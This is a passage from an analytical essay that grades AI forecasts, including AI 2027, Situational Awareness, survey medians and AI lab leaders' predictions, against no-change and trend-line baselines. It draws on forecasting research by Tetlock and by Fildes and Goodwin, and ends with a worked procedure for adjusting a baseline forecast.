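On the three questions that resolved, the median forecast had an average Brier score of 0.26, much better than the 0.98 for a no-change rule set at 1%. Answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. If the organisers had ruled "no" on persuasion instead of cancelling the question, the respondents' average would have been 0.23, and they would have beaten that baseline too. All four ratings also depend on the same company's decisions, so they provide less evidence than four independent tests would.

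Respondents were wrong about biological weapons largely because they focused on one of the two criteria for OpenAI's "high" level. A model qualified if it either helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or gave people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known one. Epoch AI found that many respondents argued, probably correctly, that the first criterion was too hard to meet, but they gave too little weight to the second.

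Specialists made a similar mistake. In a 2025 biosecurity study by the Forecasting Research Institute, biology experts and superforecasters predicted when a language model would match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most expected this to happen in about 2030 or later. In tests that spring, OpenAI's o3 already appeared to be at that level.

The milestone date here is censored in the other direction, because the scorer knows that it came before the test but not how long before. The forecasts were therefore at least five years too late, and the milestone may already have been reached when they were made. A no-change baseline fails in the same way, because it starts from what people believe models can do today. That belief is usually right for a benchmark with a public leaderboard, but few people test models on dangerous biology and fewer publish the results,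 so testing the current model first may be the easiest way to improve a forecast there.

### The State of AI Report against "it will not happen"

The State of AI Report gives no probabilities with its predictions, so the simplest baseline is a rule that answers "no" to each one. With half credit for partial hits, the report scores 57% and the rule 43%. If partial hits count as failures, the rule scores higher, 52% to 48%. The authors graded the 13 partial hits themselves and advise readers to treat those verdicts "with appropriate suspicion".

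The subjects differ more clearly. For the predictions made up to 2024, with half credit again:

| Subject | Predictions | State of AI Report | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and research | 26 | 67% | 33% |
| Hardware, investment and geopolitics | 16 | 41% | 59% |

The predictions did well on what companies and researchers would build, but worse than the no-change rule on deals, share prices and governments. The authors blame timing for many of the misses. When a prediction comes true a year late, it counts as a miss and the no-change rule is scored as correct. In 2018, for example, the authors predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an open part of the trade conflict between the United States and China, which was wrong for 2019 but right by 2022.

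Only two of their ten predictions from 2025 came true in full, the lowest share of any year. Five partly came true and three failed.

Even a tie with the rule could reflect skill, because the authors chose which events to predict. If events this specific normally happen one time in five, about 14 of the 69 predictions should have come true, and 33 did. But one in five is only a guess. Market prices for each prediction on the day of publication would show how surprising the hits were.

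## Scoring scenarios and statements from AI laboratories

Survey forecasters give a number for each question, but a scenario's predictions can be scattered through a story. The scorer therefore lists every dated, checkable claim before looking up what happened. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own AI research during 2027. Most of the checkable numbers are in the footnotes. For example, the main text for mid-2025 describes AI agents that few people use, while the forecast that they will score 65% on OSWorld is in a footnote.

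Even these claims are open to argument, because *AI 2027* never defined "mid-2025". One of its co-authors explained in July 2025, in a comment on an outside check called *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), that each number was meant for the end of its period, in this case the end of August. He agreed that the middle of the period was also a natural reading.

Some of the scenario's claims were already true when it was published. The scenario describes companies writing a document about how their models should behave and training the models on it, which the AI Futures Project admits was an easy prediction. According to *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, an early tracker gave the scenario "100% accuracy" by counting claims that were obvious, very general or already true. A no-change forecast would also have been right about the claims that were already true.

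The scorer also has to separate the scenario's dates from its authors' median forecasts. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their medians were later. By July 2025 those medians ranged from about 2028 to 2033. If AGI arrives in 2030, the scenario would be three years early, but an author with a median of 2030 would be exactly right.

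### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that its numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Individual items varied widely.

On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. The AI Futures Project gives the starting score as 72%, so the score rose by only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or 19%. This understates the progress, because 72% is about what o3 scored with the best of several attempts, while 74.5% came from single attempts. Readers of *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* supplied figures that allow a fairer comparison. With single attempts throughout, the score rose from 62.3% to 74.5%, which is 54% of the predicted gain. With several attempts throughout, it rose from 70.3% to 80.2%, or 67% of the predicted gain.

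OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario. A private company's valuation usually changes only when it raises money or sells shares, so the grade for this prediction depends heavily on the date of the check. According to a co-author, valuations had roughly caught up with the scenario by spring 2026.

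Progress on METR's time horizon at 80% success was 1.04 times the pace predicted by a corrected curve from the scenario's timeline model, but only 0.66 times the pace predicted by the mistaken curve published in April 2025. The score should use the published curve because it was the forecast on record.

Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The AI Futures Project's best guess in February was that no company had done a training run clearly larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, but the project was very unsure because companies publish so little about training.

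In August 2026, the project raised its overall estimate to about 75% of the predicted pace, with a range of 70% to 90% depending on the measures and the averaging method. Part of the rise may come from a change in what it counted, since the new grade left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor SWE-Bench result, and the late-2025 compute predictions. A scorer would have to grade the same items on both dates to find out whether progress had caught up with the scenario.

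### Grading your own scenario

The AI Futures Project chose the items, estimated the unobservable ones and decided how to average them. Outsiders came to different conclusions about the mid-2025 predictions. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* suggested that the benchmark milestones might take twice as long as predicted. In September, *Checking in on AI-2027* estimated that progress was only about a month behind, although it used the revised version of OSWorld. A one-month delay over the five months from April to the end of August means progress was at about 83% of the predicted pace.

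A critique on the blog Second Thoughts objected to the choice of measures. The prediction that matters most for the story is how much AI speeds up AI research, and the February grade on that measure was only 17%. The higher overall figure mainly reflected benchmarks and data centres.

Two co-authors replied that the 17% is misleading because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in April 2025. Suppose a scenario starts with AI making research 10% faster and predicts 20% a year later. Its author then decides that the speed-up was really 1% at the start and is now 12%. Measured from the original 10%, it has risen only 2 of the predicted 10 points, but measured from the corrected 1%, it has risen 11. The co-authors are right that the rate of increase was close to their prediction. But they set the starting level too high, and that error would have misled anyone using the scenario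 to plan for 2026.

The scenario also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The AI Futures Project now thinks the lead among the top American companies was two months at most. The scenario predicted that China would begin nationalising its AI research in mid-2026, but there was no sign of that by August, so a forecast of no change would have been right.

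### A line drawn in April 2025

None of these grades compares the scenario with a baseline. *AI 2027* says that its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on "extrapolating straight lines", so a trend line should be hard for it to beat. Each trend in the next table uses data up to April 2025, and the benchmark trends are in log-odds. The SWE-Bench trend follows the single-attempt scores of successive Claude Sonnet models, from 33.4% in June 2024 to 62.3% in February 2025. The OSWorld trend runs from 12.2% in April 2024 to 38.1% a year later. The RE-Bench trend is the forecast Pimpale and colleagues published in early 2025.

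| Prediction | No change | Trend | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, August 2025 | 62% | 80% | 85% | 74.5% |
| OSWorld, August 2025 | 38% | 53% | 65% | 45% in mid-July |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $5.5 billion | $22 billion | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's computing capacity, end of 2025 | 0.6 GW | 1.8 GW | 2 GW | 1.9 GW |
| RE-Bench, early 2026 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.3 | At least 1.13 |
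| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $5.5 billion | $62 billion | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), one of the scenario's supplements, starts from the fourfold growth in OpenAI's yearly revenue, from $1 billion in 2023 to about $4 billion in 2024. The revenue trend uses the same growth. The capacity figures come from OpenAI, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries*. OpenAI published them after April 2025, so a forecaster working that month would have had rougher figures.

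The scenario clearly beat a no-change forecast on revenue, capacity and RE-Bench. On SWE-Bench it won narrowly, with an error of 10.5 points against 12.2, and it would have lost if the no-change forecast had started from 65%, the best score on the public leaderboard that March. On OSWorld it beat the no-change forecast only if the actual score passed 51.5% by the end of August.

The forecast was as accurate as the trend baseline on OpenAI's revenue and capacity, less accurate on SWE-Bench and more accurate on RE-Bench. On OSWorld, the trend baseline was more accurate unless the August score was above 59%.

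The scenario's forecast for September 2026 was too low because Dean expected revenue growth to slow. Tripling each year from $5.5 billion gives almost exactly the scenario's $38 billion, while repeating the previous fourfold growth gives $62 billion. Anthropic led in September with around $65 billion, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. If OpenAI's $50 billion is the fairer comparison, the scenario and the fourfold trend were about equally accurate.

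Critics in 2025 mostly worried that the revenue forecasts were too high. *Comments on "AI 2027"* called it implausible that OpenAI would earn $140 billion in 2027, when the company itself expected to pass $125 billion only in 2029. It is still unclear whether OpenAI will reach $140 billion in 2027, but revenue has since grown faster than either the critic expected or the scenario forecast.

Time horizons are the best evidence that the scenario predicted something the trend missed. By November 2025, METR's original seven-month doubling time was too slow by a factor of two, whereas the corrected curve, which steepens over time, was on schedule. But at 80% success, that curve reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Estimates extrapolated from other benchmarks put the current figure at roughly six to nine hours, so the curve now looks too high by a factor of 13 to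 20. At 50% success, the seven-month trend from April 2025 gives a little over seven hours for November 2026, and METR reported about 40, so the trend was too low by a factor of about five. Because the corrected curve steepens, even a twentyfold shortfall might mean a delay of only some months.

### The part of the story that no line predicts

The near-term grades can't show whether the scenario is right about 2027, when it predicts that AI will speed up AI research. *AI 2027* calls this part much less predictable and says the year's events could unfold up to five times slower or faster. If progress continues at 65% of the predicted pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. That calculation assumes the pace measured on revenue and benchmarks also applies to a feedback loop that had barely begun.

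The first evidence about the feedback loop was METR's November 2026 estimate that AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reaches five months later. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast in total, the low end of METR's range, AI accounts for a factor of about 1.2.

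If the central estimate is right, the scenario was more accurate on this point than its authors' later forecasts. Their timelines lengthened during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of their model gave a speed-up of 1.7 by November less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

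That forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The ledger needs a field for such conditions, because if governments or companies slow development down, the forecast can't be scored as a miss.

### "Situational Awareness" after two years

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". A scorecard from two years later rated three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

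One of the successful forecasts was a trend extrapolation. Aschenbrenner expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, a combined gain of about tenfold. An audit after one year found this roughly supported, with individual models within about a factor of three of the line. This result shows that the trend continued, but it doesn't show that he could forecast better than the trend. Investment in data centres grew faster than he had projected. The third success was the forecast that AI would outdo college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026. The scorecard based this judgement on benchmarks such as GDPval, on which GPT-5.4 scored about 83%.

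The prediction rated as wrong was that freely downloadable models would fade as American companies kept their methods secret. In mid-2026, the best of them were about three to six months behind the leading proprietary models. Aschenbrenner used the prediction to argue that locking down the laboratories would give the United States a lasting advantage, and a lead of a few months is too short for that, even though the very best models are still proprietary.

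The scorecard's most useful feature is that it specifies in advance what would change a verdict. For example, the verdict on downloadable models goes back to "open" if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two consecutive generations of models. But "on track" is a provisional grade that can't be used in a Brier score, and "strikingly plausible" isn't a probability, so the essay can't be scored for calibration, whatever happens in 2027.

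### What laboratory leaders said

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest public predictions" about AI. By 15 August 2026, five of its twelve predictions had settled, and only one, an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. Answering "no" every time would have been right on four of the five. Three of the four misses came from laboratory leaders, but loud predictions are a biased sample, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate laboratory leaders are in general.

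In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, so by September 2025 at the latest. AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. A scorer would need a survey of programmers or a large sample of published code to check the claim for all the world's software, and only Anthropic has the data to check it for the company's own code. The scorer would also have to decide whether to count code that a person rewrites or throws away.

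Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would arrive "probably next year, within two years". That gives two deadlines, the end of 2025 and April 2026. AI Forecast Ledger used the first deadline and marked the claim as missed. Musk has since moved his date to the end of 2026. Scoring the claim also requires a test for "smarter", because an AI that solves famous mathematics problems can still fail at tasks most adults find easy. Success has to mean either beating the best person at nearly everything or beating everyone at something.

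Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger also calls this a miss. But the AI Futures Project gave *AI 2027* credit for a similar prediction about coding agents, citing Claude Code, an Anthropic product that was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025. Both verdicts are defensible because Altman set no threshold for joining the workforce, and a statement that something "may" happen, read literally, can't be wrong.

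Todd takes a more favourable view of company leaders. He finds that they were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. They could still have missed repeatedly, since a prediction that comes true late counts as a miss. But Todd worked out this correction for lateness after seeing the results, so testing it would mean applying it to statements whose deadlines are still ahead.

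One such statement is Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Amodei's definition of the term includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, then tries to define it precisely enough to check. Redwood Research thinks the prediction is unlikely to come true and regrets that Anthropic made no intermediate predictions, which would have let outsiders see by 2026 whether the main one was on track.

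### Targets a company can define

A target differs from a forecast because the company that sets it can work towards it and decide when it has been met. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had reached the goal by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

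A no-change forecast would have been wrong by OpenAI's measure, but OpenAI's target also exceeded the trend. In autumn 2025, METR's published time horizon for GPT-5 was 138 minutes. Extending it to September 2026 gives eight to 12 hours at 50% success, depending on whether the scorer uses METR's doubling time since 2019 or since 2023. That is about a day of work, which is short of the few days in the target.

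Whether OpenAI beat the trend depends on how often the intern has to succeed, which the definition doesn't specify. At 50% success, METR's November horizon of about a working week is long enough for tasks of a few days. At 80%, the extrapolated horizons of six to nine hours are too short, and the figure derived from OpenAI's internal work is only about 16 minutes. The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI made large progress on a goal it had named a year earlier, but much weaker evidence that it can forecast, because OpenAI set the goal, interpreted it and measured the result.

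Spending plans are easier to check. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If capacity kept tripling each year, as it did from 2023 to 2025, it would reach about 17 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an example of "low double-digit", which would require 2.5-fold yearly growth. If the actual figure is closer to 12, OpenAI's forecast will have been more accurate than the trend, mostly because OpenAI knew which contracts it was going to sign.

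OpenAI's next target is to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. An outside scorer could make that target checkable by asking OpenAI to name the research tasks, the required success rate and an independent judge before the deadline.

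## Where expert judgment adds value

Researchers compared expert judgment with simple rules in other fields decades before anyone did so for AI, and on far more forecasts. Their results help show when a forecaster should depart from a trend line, and by how much.

### Political experts and "more of the same"

The best-known comparison is in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. It covered 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10 (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

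In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than algorithms that always predicted more of the same. Experts who applied one big idea to every subject did worse than random guessing. Those who drew on many sources and doubted themselves sometimes narrowly beat the algorithms, but formal statistical models beat everyone.

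Expertise has some value, although people often cite the book as proof that it has none. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, list the subjects on which experts struggled to beat a base rate: changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. They also scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not which borders would move. The experts in the original study also had little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and nobody could publicly win or lose.

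Tetlock's experts gave too much probability to change, according to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*. On AI benchmarks, forecasters have more often expected too little change. Governments and borders mostly stay the same from year to year, while AI scores have kept rising. Tetlock's result is a good reason to start from a simple rule, but it doesn't show whether AI experts will expect too much change or too little.

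### Forecasting contests

In 1982, Spyros Makridakis organised an open contest to forecast 1,001 data series. *The Benefits of Systematic Forecasting for Organizations* (Makridakis, Bonnell and colleagues, 2020) reports that complex statistical methods were no more accurate than simple ones, and that averaging several methods improved accuracy.

Critics objected that real forecasters know things that aren't in the data, such as a coming strike or price rise. *The M2-competition* (Makridakis, Chatfield and colleagues, 1993) tested this by giving five forecasters 29 series, 23 of them from four companies, and letting them question the companies. The forecasters predicted 15 months ahead, received feedback, and did the same a year later. Their accuracy was about the same as in the earlier contest. But according to MOFC's *M2 competition*, Chatfield thought they had less access than a company's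 own staff would. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the kind of inside knowledge an AI laboratory has doesn't improve forecasts.

Forecasters can beat simple rules. In the 2018 contest, the 16 best methods were on average almost 5% more accurate than a common benchmark. But in a later financial forecasting contest, only 38 of 163 teams beat a simple benchmark, and only three did so in all 12 months, according to *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023).

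*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) is the study closest in design to the AI comparisons. Teams of social scientists forecast 12 American measures, such as life satisfaction and political polarisation, for each month of a year. The study compared their forecasts with the historical average, a random walk and a straight line. In the first round, which began early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the scientists clearly beat all three baselines on only one measure. Six months later, with newer data, they clearly beat all three on five. Teams were more accurate when they had studied the subject, used simple models and worked from past data.

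### Managers who adjust a forecast

The most useful evidence for AI forecasting is about people who adjust statistical forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 demand forecasts from a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Managers had adjusted 75% of them.

At the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference or made the forecast worse. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because large changes take nerve, so managers make them only when they have reliable information. Forecasters seemed to make many of the small changes mainly to show that they were still doing their job.

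Downward adjustments also helped much more than upward ones, over a third of which went in the wrong direction. If the companies had made only downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged.

The retailer's upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would almost certainly be enough rather than how much customers would probably buy. Readers of *AI 2027* face a similar problem when they treat its most likely year for AGI as its median.

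A larger analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that forecasters' adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. It found little evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked.

The advice to distrust upward adjustments may not carry over to AI, because survey medians for AI benchmarks have mostly been too low. Laboratory staff may still be as optimistic as a sales department. The finding about the size of adjustments is more likely to carry over, because it depends on how good a reason the forecaster has. Cotra's forecast for the ECI in 2026, for example, was half a point below the trend, which was an adjustment in the wrong direction but too small to matter.

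### Five places where judgment could beat the line

A trend line assumes that the future continues the past, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau, as Sarma and colleagues point out. A person might predict one, or might know something that isn't in the data. The AI record has five situations where a person could have this advantage, each with at least one success and one failure.

A new benchmark has little history to extrapolate. At the end of 2024, extending a line through FrontierMath's only two scores gave a forecast of 99% for the following year, while the survey median of 40% was almost exactly right. LEAP's experts did much worse on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), where AI passed their 2026 forecast soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

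Forecasts on new benchmarks may come to require less expert judgment. On the ability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year. A forecaster can extend that trend and convert it into a score on a benchmark that few models have been tested on, so a handful of results would be enough for a baseline.

Experts can sometimes use public results that aren't yet in the data series. Steinhardt's MMLU forecast beat the trend line partly because he calculated that two existing models could together score well above the official record. When he published this in July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was below that combined score. Its forecasters had another month to update, but the actual June 2023 score still fell far outside their final distribution. Forecasters can also overreact to news. Cotra raised her guess for METR's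 time horizon from 24 hours to more than 100 after one impressive model, but the latest figure is about 40 hours.

When scores approach a benchmark's ceiling, a person may know that the last few problems are unusually hard or have faulty answers. The Metaculus crowd's MATH forecast for 2025 was much closer to the actual score than the trend line was when measured in log-odds, though not in percentage points. But on SWE-Bench Verified, survey respondents expected a score near 90%, and AI reached only about 81%. Even strong forecasters made this mistake. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project finished 10th out of 413 on the survey's leaderboard, but SWE-Bench was his worst question relative to the other entrants because he expected too much progress.

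Changes in training methods or spending can also break a trend. XPT experts expected spending on the largest training run to grow faster than the trend, and it did.

The evidence against expert judgment comes from Greenblatt, who saw good arguments at the start of 2025 for very fast progress. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and he thought this might plausibly bring METR's time horizon to eight hours by August. The expansion happened, but its effect was much smaller than he had thought possible, and GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes. METR's seven-month trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives about 95 minutes. The trend was too low by a factor of 1.4, while eight hours was too high by a factor of 3.5.

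Finally, a forecaster can choose which trend to extend. Cotra based her FrontierMath forecast for 2026 on the ECI instead of the benchmark's own short history, and so far the forecast looks more accurate than a line through that history.

Greenblatt's choice of a slower trend in August 2025 turned out less well. He calculated that the time horizon had doubled every 135 days that year, but he suspected a one-time jump when o3 came out, so he expected it to double about every 170 days from then on. Between GPT-5's release and METR's update in November 2026, the time horizon would have grown 6.8-fold at the 170-day rate and 11-fold at the 135-day rate. The 135-day rate comes closer to the reported 40 hours, whether it starts from GPT-5's original 138 minutes or the revised 214.

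Sarma and colleagues suggest comparing several independent trends and being more confident when they agree than when they diverge. This is sensible, but AI trends are rarely independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### How judgment loses

Some forecasters ignore the trend by reacting too little to new data. In a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2013, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues found that people both underreacted and overreacted to news, but underreaction reduced accuracy more. LEAP's experts may have underreacted in spring 2026, when their forecast for the 80% time horizon matched METR's old doubling time instead of the shorter one METR had published in January.

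Some forecasters throw away old data. Managers at one company that Fildes and Goodwin studied never used figures more than three years old because "back then the trends were different." Fildes and Goodwin found no sign that the managers had tested this. AI trends do sometimes change, as the faster growth since 2024 shows, but a forecaster still has to check whether they have.

Another mistake is to assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. This misled forecasters on MATH and Cybench, and it may also have influenced the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016. Depending on the region where respondents had studied, the median predicted wait for a machine that could replace truck drivers was 10 to 13 years. For surgeons it was 31 to 46 years, and for AI researchers 80 to 124. The forecast for AI researchers isn't settled, because the question was about the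 whole job. But OpenAI says it already has a system that does an intern's research tasks, so a wait until 2096 or later looks far too long. It is more useful to ask whether a computer can check the work automatically, because companies can train models on work that can be checked this way.

Forecasters also give intervals that are too narrow. In 2022, Steinhardt and the XPT's experts gave almost the same median forecast for the 2024 MATH score, but his 95th percentile was a score of 97.5%, while theirs was 95%. A year later, Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that the score would exceed 97.5% and a 15% chance that it would exceed 95%, so the experts' upper limit looked too low even though their median was reasonable.

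Practice seems to improve calibration. Gardner and Tetlock describe weather forecasters as among the best-calibrated professionals, because they make explicit predictions and quickly learn the results. Members of Tetlock's tournament team were about as well calibrated. Someone who forecasts AI benchmarks once a year gets far less feedback.

Theories about company incentives are risky because people can find one for almost any outcome. Cybench respondents expected companies to hide high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny, but a company might equally publish them to show that it takes the danger seriously. Fildes and Goodwin retell an example from financial news. After US forces captured Saddam Hussein in 2003, the price of US government bonds rose and then fell within half an hour, and Bloomberg used his capture to explain both movements.

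### Who chose the line?

One objection to all these comparisons is that somebody had to choose the trend. If an expert chose which measure to extend, over which years and on what scale, the expert deserves part of the credit for the trend line's success. With METR's data from January 2026, for example, changing the starting year changed a one-year forecast almost fivefold.

Fixing a rule in advance removes most of this freedom to choose which years the baseline uses. The Forecasting Collaborative published its analysis plan beforehand and, for one of its baselines, fitted straight lines to randomly chosen stretches of the data. This shows what someone would get by extrapolating without knowing which years matter. Someone scoring AI forecasts could do the same by averaging the errors from every reasonable window, so that no single starting year determines the result.

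How well the social scientists did still depends on what they are compared with. They clearly beat all three simple rules on one measure in the first round and five in the second, but they beat the average of the rules on three measures in the first round and seven in the second. At least one rule did about as well as the scientists, or better, on 11 of the 12 measures in the first round and eight in the second. This last comparison is unfair to the scientists, because nobody could have known beforehand which rule would do best on each measure.

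Choosing what to measure always takes judgment. METR's staff invented the time horizon, and Epoch AI built the ECI, because they thought these measures would track progress better than the alternatives. That was useful expert judgment, and it benefits both the baseline and everyone who makes a forecast afterwards. Comparing a panel's forecast with the published trend therefore shows what the panel added when it made the forecast, which is what someone deciding whether to pay for a panel needs to know.

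The objection is strongest for events with no data series to extrapolate, such as an AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The base rate then depends on how many past contests the scorer counts, so a narrow win or loss against it is weak evidence about the forecaster's skill.

### A procedure for adjusting the baseline

A 2015 survey cited in *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, found that 55.6% of company forecasts combined rules with judgment and 15.6% used judgment alone. But few companies can tell whether the judgment helped. Fildes and Goodwin found that 69% of the companies they surveyed said they recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

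Suppose the best score on a coding benchmark is 40% at the end of 2026, and Ana, Ben and Carla want to forecast it for the end of 2027. They agree to forecast the median, not a safe upper limit. The odds of solving a problem have grown by a factor of 1.5 every six months. If this trend continues through 2027, the odds will rise from 2:3 to 3:2, so the baseline forecast is 60%. They write down this forecast and its interval before discussing anything else.

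Each forecaster then privately lists reasons to depart from the baseline and assigns each one an adjustment in log-odds. An adjustment of 0.1 changes a probability near 60% by about 2.4 percentage points. The forecasters compare and discuss their lists, make any changes, and average the results.

| Reason | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model did very well on a similar benchmark | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
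| Companies may stop publishing scores | 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Some problems have faulty answers | −0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Writing down forecasts before discussing them keeps the first person to speak from anchoring everyone else's estimate. Discussion is still worthwhile, because Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters were roughly 10% more accurate when they worked in teams or prediction markets than when they worked alone. Training to avoid common biases added about another 10%. Averaging the forecasts also helps, as the XPT's group medians showed, but it can't remove an error that all three people share.

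The group has agreed to ignore any average adjustment smaller than 0.15, the size of a typical half-yearly shock in this series. That removes the adjustment for faulty answers and leaves a total of +0.3, which raises the forecast from 60% to 67%. They move the baseline's interval up by the same amount but don't narrow it, because none of their reasons makes the future more certain.

At the end of 2027, the best score is 75%. The group scores the baseline, its own forecast, and what the forecast would have been without each adjustment.

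| Forecast | Score | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 0.69 |
| Group's forecast | 67% | 0.39 |
| Without the adjustment for the new model | 53% | 0.99 |
| Without the adjustment for unpublished scores | 73% | 0.09 |

The group's skill against the baseline is 0.43. The adjustment for the new model reduced the error by 0.60, and the theory about company incentives increased it by 0.30. If the group had scored only its final forecast, it would have counted the forecast as a success and might have used the same theory again.

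An adjustment can also reduce the error in a single forecast when the reason for it is wrong. If the best score had been 65% and every company had published its scores as usual, the incentive adjustment would still have reduced the error by 0.30 by offsetting too large an adjustment for the new model. The group should therefore also record whether each reason proved correct.

Over many questions, the group can check whether its adjustments are the right size. For each question, A is the total adjustment and G is the gap between the outcome and the baseline, both in log-odds. The best multiplier for past adjustments is

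Σ(A × G) / Σ(A²)

A multiplier of 1 means the adjustments were about the right size, 0.5 means they were twice as large as they should have been, and a negative value means they mostly went the wrong way. Suppose the group adjusted by +0.3, +0.5 and −0.2, and the gaps were +0.7, +0.2 and −0.1. The multiplier is 0.33/0.38, or 0.87, so the group would shrink its next adjustment slightly. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that correcting adjusted forecasts for bias improved them, but they had thousands of forecasts. Three questions are far too few to estimate the multiplier reliably, and three coding benchmarks in the same year would provide little more evidence than one.
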